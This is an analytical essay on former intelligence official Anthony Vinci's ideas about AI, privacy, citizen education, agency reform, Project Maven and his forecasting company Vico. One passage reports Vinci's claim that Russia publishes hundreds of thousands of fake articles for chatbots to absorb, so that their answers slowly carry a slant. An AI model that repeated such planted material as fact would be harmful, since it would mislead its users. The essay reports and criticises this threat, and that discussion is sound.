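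Biological monitoring would involve even more private information. Vinci called biological threats the biggest possible threat and COVID a warning, and he has accused Chinese companies such as BGI Genomics of collecting people's DNA. Spotting a genetically engineered disease early requires tracking what is making people ill, which may mean handling medical records or genetic codes. He thinks the government neither could nor should do all of this monitoring, so he wants companies and nonprofits to do part of it.

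Giving the data to a company doesn't make it safe. In 2023 hackers stole information on 6.9 million customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. Collecting less personal data would be better. American health officials already work with a private company to test waste water from aircraft. The tests can show that a new virus has arrived without showing who carried it. This fits Vinci's idea of a partnership and avoids most of the privacy problem he worries about.

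### Teaching citizens to think like spies

Vinci wants citizens to protect themselves because he doesn't want the intelligence agencies to do it. He told the panel that nobody wants the CIA telling them what to read on social media or getting into their phones to install a protective app. He takes this further than many people in his field would. He said on From the Crows' Nest that an American podcaster who is a known agent of a foreign service still has a First Amendment right to speak, and that the government shouldn't shut the podcast down. He would have the agencies go after the foreign service and private groups warn the audience.

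He also said it was right to close the federal office that tracked foreign influence campaigns, because Americans don't like an intelligence agency monitoring what they read about politics. But private groups probably couldn't trace many of these campaigns without government help. In September 2024 the Justice Department charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly funding a Tennessee company that published videos by American commentators. The commentators said they hadn't known where the money came from. If that's true, their viewers were unlikely to find out on their own. American law also gives the government an option besides censoring these campaigns or ignoring them, since it generally requires people doing political work for a foreign government to register and disclose that work.

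Vinci's preferred defence is education. He wants Americans to learn, perhaps starting in grade school, to recognise foreign data collection and information operations and to check a claim against several sources. His precedent is cybersecurity, which hardly anybody had heard of in 1993. Years of training by companies and nonprofits then taught people to change their passwords and watch for fraudulent emails. He concedes that companies had a financial reason to protect their computers and have less reason to protect their employees' minds, so he expects schools and nonprofits to do most of the teaching.

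Gerstell doubts that shifting more of the burden of national security onto individuals is "desirable, realistic, or likely to be effective", though he doesn't object to people being more careful about their data. Dearlove thought public education was feasible, but expected a lot of resistance until people took the threat more seriously. Keen joked that he was too busy with his show to be James Bond. Most people are similarly busy with jobs and children, and won't spend their evenings checking where a video came from.

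Vinci's own examples support the doubters. The Salt Typhoon hackers broke into telephone companies, and training customers would not have stopped them. Customers could have used encrypted messaging apps, but they had no practical way to keep phone companies from holding their call records. Training might help more against propaganda, but Vinci expects future propaganda to be very hard to notice. At a lunch in Paris in April 2026, which jacksoncostyle reported in *Lunch With A Spy*, he said that Russia was publishing hundreds of thousands of fake articles for chatbots to absorb. Over three or four years, he said, a chatbot could persuade someone that Taiwan wasn't worth defending. He advised being sceptical and checking several sources. That works against a single false story, but much less well against a slight slant in thousands of answers, especially if the other sources have absorbed the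 same articles.

Some of his ideas go beyond self-defence. After Ukraine attacked Russia with drones it had smuggled into the country, he suggested that Americans' phones could help to detect a similar attack. Ukrainians already report drones and missiles through a phone app, which collects little data about its users because they choose when to send a report. A network of phones that listened automatically would be much more intrusive. It would record where people are and what is happening around them, which is the kind of data Vinci doesn't want China to have.

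He also told Kalb that he wants ordinary people to have tools as powerful as those of intelligence agencies, and his company is building some. But he told Atlantik-Brücke that governments should be able to limit public access to the most dangerous AI models while still using them for national security. Each position is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that citizens would have equal tools only until the government considered those tools too dangerous for the public.

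### Who would watch the watchers?

At the Council on Foreign Relations, an audience member asked Vinci how to control the apps and data brokers that sell personal information to anybody, and how to educate the public. Vinci answered only the question about education. Weiner, the New York police official, came closer to answering the one about data sales. She said people worry about government surveillance but willingly give private companies every sensitive detail about themselves, and that the Constitution restrains only the government.

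Weiner is right about the companies, but she separates them too sharply from the government, which is one of their customers. A report that the Director of National Intelligence's office declassified in 2023 confirmed that intelligence agencies buy large amounts of commercial data about people. An American Enterprise Institute article argues that government buyers owe the public oversight of how they use such data, including by the courts. Congress addressed foreign buyers in 2024, when it barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to companies under Chinese control. Stricter limits on what companies may collect would protect people from both governments without requiring anything of schoolchildren. It's odd that Vinci says so little about reducing the amount of personal data available to steal, since his plan is built around the theft of that data.

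Earlier in the discussion, the panel's chair, Barton Gellman, who had reported on the Snowden documents, asked Vinci about the politicization of intelligence. Gellman recalled Bill Clinton attacking an intelligence estimate on Haiti and Dick Cheney trying to change analysts' conclusions about weapons of mass destruction, and asked whether anything happening now was new or worse. When Gellman wouldn't let him pass on the question, Vinci said that presidents had always been tempted to misuse intelligence and that nothing was fundamentally different. But he saw a dangerous cycle in which foreign spying now affects ordinary people, more intelligence becomes public through leaks and declassification, and politicians therefore use it more.

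He explained why the problem might be growing but declined to say whether one administration was worse than another. His plan would reinforce the cycle he described. If the agencies shared far more intelligence with companies, nonprofits and citizens, politicians would have more of it to quote selectively and could choose which groups received it.

The publisher of Vinci's book promises espionage that is "more ethical, transparent and democratized", and the description of the Secrets and Spies episode *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution with Anthony Vinci* (2025) mentions the need to avoid "becoming the thing we're fighting". In his interviews, though, he protects civil liberties mainly by keeping intelligence agencies out of certain jobs, such as policing speech. On the panel and the two podcasts, he said a good deal about what citizens and companies should do, but he didn't name a court,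 inspector or congressional committee to oversee how they did it. Gerstell, once the NSA's top lawyer, mentions no such proposal in his review of the book.

By Edgar's account, he and a growing team of privacy officials spent seven years reviewing the government's most secret surveillance programmes and helped bring legally doubtful ones under the supervision of Congress and the courts. A company or volunteer group that took over part of an agency's work wouldn't automatically have anyone doing that job.

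## Why do US agencies struggle to adopt AI, and what has he tried?

Vinci thinks the agencies that would have to carry out his plan are badly set up for it. Their leaders trained in older methods. The biggest agencies each specialise in one type of source, which separates data that an AI system could usefully learn from together. They also employ too few people who can build such a system, or even tell whether one works.

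These faults reinforce one another. An engineer who joins an agency run by former case officers may doubt that she will ever lead it. If she leaves, the next leaders will be former case officers too.

### Battleships and new offices

Vinci compares the agencies with the US Navy, which stayed attached to battleships while aircraft carriers were making them obsolete. Many admirals in the 1930s did still expect big guns to decide the next war, but the Navy built carriers anyway. It had seven large ones when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and had ordered eleven more in 1940.

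The way the Navy managed this is more useful to Vinci than the attachment itself. William Moffett, a former battleship captain, ran the Navy's aviation bureau from 1921 to 1933 and made flying a proper career for officers. In 1926 Congress required carrier commanders to be qualified in aviation. Ernest King learned to fly in his late forties, commanded a carrier, and led the Navy in the Second World War. The Navy also tested its carriers in large exercises, and in 1929 aircraft from one of them made a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal.

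An intelligence agency could copy both methods without reorganising, by opening its top jobs to data scientists and by having AI and analysts answer the same questions for a year and recording which did better. The comparison would matter because AI probably won't replace the old methods as completely as carriers replaced battleships. For example, it may be far better at counting aircraft but no better at recruiting a spy.

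In his 2020 essay, Vinci proposed reorganising the agencies by merging functions they keep separate and creating new offices. One reason to merge is that keeping data separate limits what a model can learn. Suppose a Chinese destroyer is about to leave port. NGA has pictures of it, the NSA has its radio traffic, and the CIA has a source in the dockyard. If each agency trains a model only on its own data, no model can learn that a certain pattern of radio traffic usually comes two days before the ship sails.

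But a merged pool of data gives one disloyal employee much more to steal. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army analyst in Iraq, could copy about 250,000 diplomatic cables partly because the post-9/11 push for sharing had opened them to so many users. A model trained on everything might also reveal a secret to somebody who isn't cleared to know it. Mergers are also slow. The Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies in 2003 and spent years getting them to work as one. New offices are much easier to create, and the agencies have mostly created those since.

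### Vinci at NGA

When Robert Cardillo became NGA's director in 2014, he worried that the staff's pride in what they had done might stop them from asking whether it would still work. He called this the agency's "mental legacy". He told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that he put Vinci on an outside advisory board where everyone else was a former director or senior leader. Within about half a minute, Vinci sounded different from the others, and Cardillo later hired him to disrupt the agency.

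Vinci told Kalb that his outsider's view was his "superpower". According to George Mason University's biography, he also oversaw contracting and financial management as well as technology and research. A technology chief needs authority over contracts and budgets to buy new tools rather than just recommend them.

Staffing was the harder problem. NGA had fewer than ten full-time government data scientists, and turnover was about 25 per cent a year. Vinci proposed a team of 85, including engineers and others who worked on data and AI. He recalls that the plan seemed "insane" at the time.

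At that rate of loss, a team of 85 would need about 21 new people a year to stay the same size, more than twice the number of data scientists NGA had when he made the proposal. To grow from nine people to 85 in two years, roughly Vinci's time at the agency, NGA would have had to hire about 46 a year, even if no new hires left in the year they joined. Keeping people mattered a great deal, because with turnover of 10 per cent the team of 85 would have needed only eight or nine replacements a year. The 25 per cent figure is uncertain, though, because in a group of nine it means that about two people left.

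NGA couldn't match private salaries, so Vinci offered engineers unusual problems, such as how to see submarines under water or spot a satellite before it attacked another. He says this won over the agency's first chief data scientist, who had a doctorate in the subject, and many of the people who came to work for him.

It is unclear how many people the hiring programme brought in. The George Mason biography calls it "successful" but gives no number, and Vinci gave none on the panel. Cardillo says that the "seeds" Vinci planted changed both NGA and the wider intelligence community, but he is praising someone he appointed. Gerstell says Vinci was central to NGA's successful effort to use private companies' satellite images. His account is better evidence because he worked at a different agency, but it concerns buying from outside more than hiring.

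One buying method from those years has lasted. In 2018 NGA began making agreements that let it try a company's product for free before deciding whether it needed one. Whitworth (2025), then NGA's director, said in his speech *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that the agency had made 53 of these agreements by May 2025, and that more than a dozen had led to a contract or a research agreement. He didn't say whose idea they were.

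### Project Maven

While at NGA, Vinci also helped oversee Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. Maven used machine learning to pick out objects in the footage so people could look at the important parts first. The military was using it by early 2018.

Vinci sat on Maven's senior steering group and executive committee, but other people ran it. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the reporter Katrina Manson names General Jack Shanahan as the director and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, as the chief who "led the real doing of it". Vinci didn't build Maven, but he deserves some credit for supporting it from an agency that later took over part of it.

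That part, NGA Maven, analyses images and video. Whitworth said in his 2025 speech that it had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024. He also said that a targeting team of 20 at Fort Bragg, using Maven tools, had matched or outperformed a cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. These figures measure use, speed and staffing, but not how often the system mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one.

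Maven also showed a limit to Vinci's recruiting pitch. Thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on the project, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract. Some engineers will give up a higher salary to work on an interesting problem, but others object to how the military will use their work.

### From Findyr to Vico

Vinci has also built tools outside government, where a founder can hire whom he likes and doesn't need to persuade a bureaucracy first. His companies have covered successive parts of the intelligence cycle. Findyr gathered data, Leviathan Analytics analysed it, and Vico forecasts future events.

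Boitnott's friendly profile, *Inside one entrepreneur's mission to forecast the world before it happens*, is the fullest published account of Vico's method. It describes a system that combines language models with checks on their output, statistical analysis of trends over time, and Bayesian reasoning, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. Vinci took the general procedure from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasters. The procedure is to start with how often similar events have happened, break the question into smaller ones, run through scenarios, and then update the estimate as news comes in.

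An invented example shows how the updating works. Suppose governments in a certain position have restricted exports of a metal one time in ten, so the starting odds are one to nine. The trade ministry then calls in the mining companies, and such a meeting is three times as likely when a restriction is coming as when one isn't. Multiplying the odds by three gives three to nine, or a probability of 25 per cent. The arithmetic is easy, but the factor of three is hard to estimate. If it were only one and a half, the probability would be 14 per cent. Boitnott doesn't explain how Vico arrives at such numbers, and a language model can supply a plausible one for almost anything.

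Vinci seems aware of this. He told Boitnott that language models alone are too unreliable for forecasting because they hallucinate, handle quantities badly and give inconsistent answers. This view is more cautious than his reply to interviewers that people hallucinate too, and it is the better one for agencies to follow.

He told Kalb that Vico forecasts "better than most people" without any classified information. That may be true, but most people forecast badly, so a more useful comparison would be with the best human forecasters, market prices, or a general-purpose chatbot that a customer already has. Neither Kalb's interview nor Boitnott's profile includes a score, a list of past forecasts, or a result from an outside contest, such as the public tournaments for automated forecasters that the forecasting site Metaculus has run.

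Customers would struggle to check the claim themselves. Vinci rightly points out that a 20 per cent risk and a 35 per cent risk call for different decisions. If Vico gives 40 separate events a 35 per cent chance, about 14 should happen if the forecasts are right, and about eight if the real chance is 20 per cent. So a few dozen forecasts can begin to expose an error that big. But Vinci also says that an improvement of one or two per cent is worth a fortune on a billion-dollar position. Distinguishing a 35 per cent chance from a 33 per cent chance would take more than 2,000 forecasts. Few hedge funds, let alone agencies, will ask about that many similar events, so they would have to rely on a record that Vico published.

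Vinci is encouraged by the finding that Tetlock's forecasters, using public information, beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed it in 2022 and found that much of the gap came from a better method of combining the forecasts from Tetlock's group. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. That result is still impressive for people without clearances, and it supports building a company like Vico, but it isn't evidence that Vico works.

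AZ Tech Roundtable 2.0's *Predicting the Future* (2026) lists hedge funds, insurers and government agencies among Vico's users, and says the service is available on the Bloomberg Terminal, the data system on many traders' desks. Vinci therefore has a direct commercial interest in telling agencies to go "all in" on AI, since he also sells to them. He doesn't hide this interest, and he made the same forecast in 2020, when he wasn't yet presenting himself as Vico's founder. The company probably isn't the source of his opinion, but his commercial interest is a good reason to ask for the scores.

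Selling to the agencies can be as frustrating as working in one. Nini Hamrick, a former DIA officer, founded the defence software company Vannevar with Brett Granberg. In Stanford GSB's *Nini Hamrick* (2026), she recalls that they spent about a year building a tool to process data from battlefields in Syria, Iraq and Afghanistan. By the time they released it in 2020, the government cared more about China and Russia. She gave about a hundred demonstrations, and perhaps one led to a request for a trial. A much simpler tool, which made foreign-language documents searchable, won a $25,000 trial that grew into a $1.3 million deployment within three months. This tool filled a gap in the agencies' technology, which is consistent with Vinci's diagnosis, but Vannevar had first guessed wrong about which gap they would pay to fill.

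### What the agencies did in 2025 and 2026

The NGA reports that Vinci cites, which "no human hands have touched", were already circulating when Whitworth described them in June 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, NGA had started labeling them "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), so readers as senior as the president could tell how they were produced.

The label has a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the result. A machine that interprets images, for example by spotting a new hangar, replaces an analyst rather than the clerk who would send out the finding. Whitworth called some products "100 percent machine-generated", so machines evidently do both jobs in some cases, but he didn't say how many.

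He also said that a person may need to double-check the machine in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. These exceptions cover most of NGA's core work, which he had described a few weeks earlier, in his speech in St Louis, as "warning, targeting, and safety".

The same speech contains a more convincing example of automation. NGA needed 7,500 new maps of Latin America and made them in about seven and a half weeks. Whitworth said the old process would have taken seven and a half years. The speedup came on a job where the agency knew exactly what the finished product should look like.

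NGA is also changing whom it employs. In Nextgov's *Want to join NGA?* (2026), Rear Admiral Michael Baker says that every new recruit must show some ability with AI and data, and that all existing staff must take training in both. The agency has about 14,500 employees, including contractors, so this effort involves far more people than Vinci's 85 specialists. It could also be much shallower, depending on what counts as "some" ability. NGA was recruiting partly to rebuild after the Trump administration's 2025 cuts, which were unrelated to its staff's understanding of AI.

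The fear of being replaced that Vinci met at NGA hasn't gone away. Whitworth said in 2025 that "we're not fearful" about AI taking people's jobs, but in April 2026 Sasha Muth, a senior personnel official, said there was "a lot of fear" among the staff, according to CyberScoop's *Spy agency officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast ‘safely’ among top challenges*. In DefenseScoop's *NGA taking cautious approach to AI adoption in human resources* (2026), Muth raises a different worry, that within five years the agency could lose much of its expertise by automating the tasks through which people learn their trade. The agency now shares Vinci's enthusiasm for AI but not his view of where it leads. Muth's colleague Jay Harless says in the same article that people will always make the final assessments and decisions.

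The DIA, where Vinci had been a case officer, fits his diagnosis better. Its chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, found separate AI projects that didn't connect, and told the director that the agency risked "driving ourselves into irrelevance". Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator* reports that the agency gave a team of 25 people a year to fix the problem. The team used a fast type of contract that the agency had neglected for years, and took one purchase from first inquiry to award in 40 days. About three years after ChatGPT came out, the team also put a chatbot, ChatDIA, on the government's top-secret network, the first of its kind there.

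Edwards (2026) reports in *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* that in August 2026 Kinney said the DIA was in the middle of a 90-day "sprint" to build its first agency-wide AI platform. According to DefenseScoop's *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations* (2026), he hoped to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, within about a year. Later, an agent that manages intelligence collection might deal directly with others that plan operations or supplies. Such agents would be close to the machine customers Vinci predicted in 2020, although Kinney would keep a person in charge of anything irreversible, such as firing weapons.

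Kinney used a small central team and quicker contracts to remove barriers between offices of one agency, which didn't require the mergers Vinci proposed. The NSA's work was at an earlier stage. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that in September the NSA's cybersecurity chief was still looking forward to AI speeding up tasks that take days or weeks.

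Other federal agencies share much of this trouble. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* attributes slow adoption to shortages of skilled staff, fear of risk, problems with procurement and funding, and low public trust in AI. Its evidence comes largely from public lists of AI projects, which the intelligence agencies don't have to supply. If departments that have never divided their work by type of source face the same obstacles, that division probably explains less than Vinci thinks, and the shortage of technical people explains more. Buying from companies like his only partly makes up for the shortage, because an agency still needs someone who can tell a good forecasting system from a bad one.
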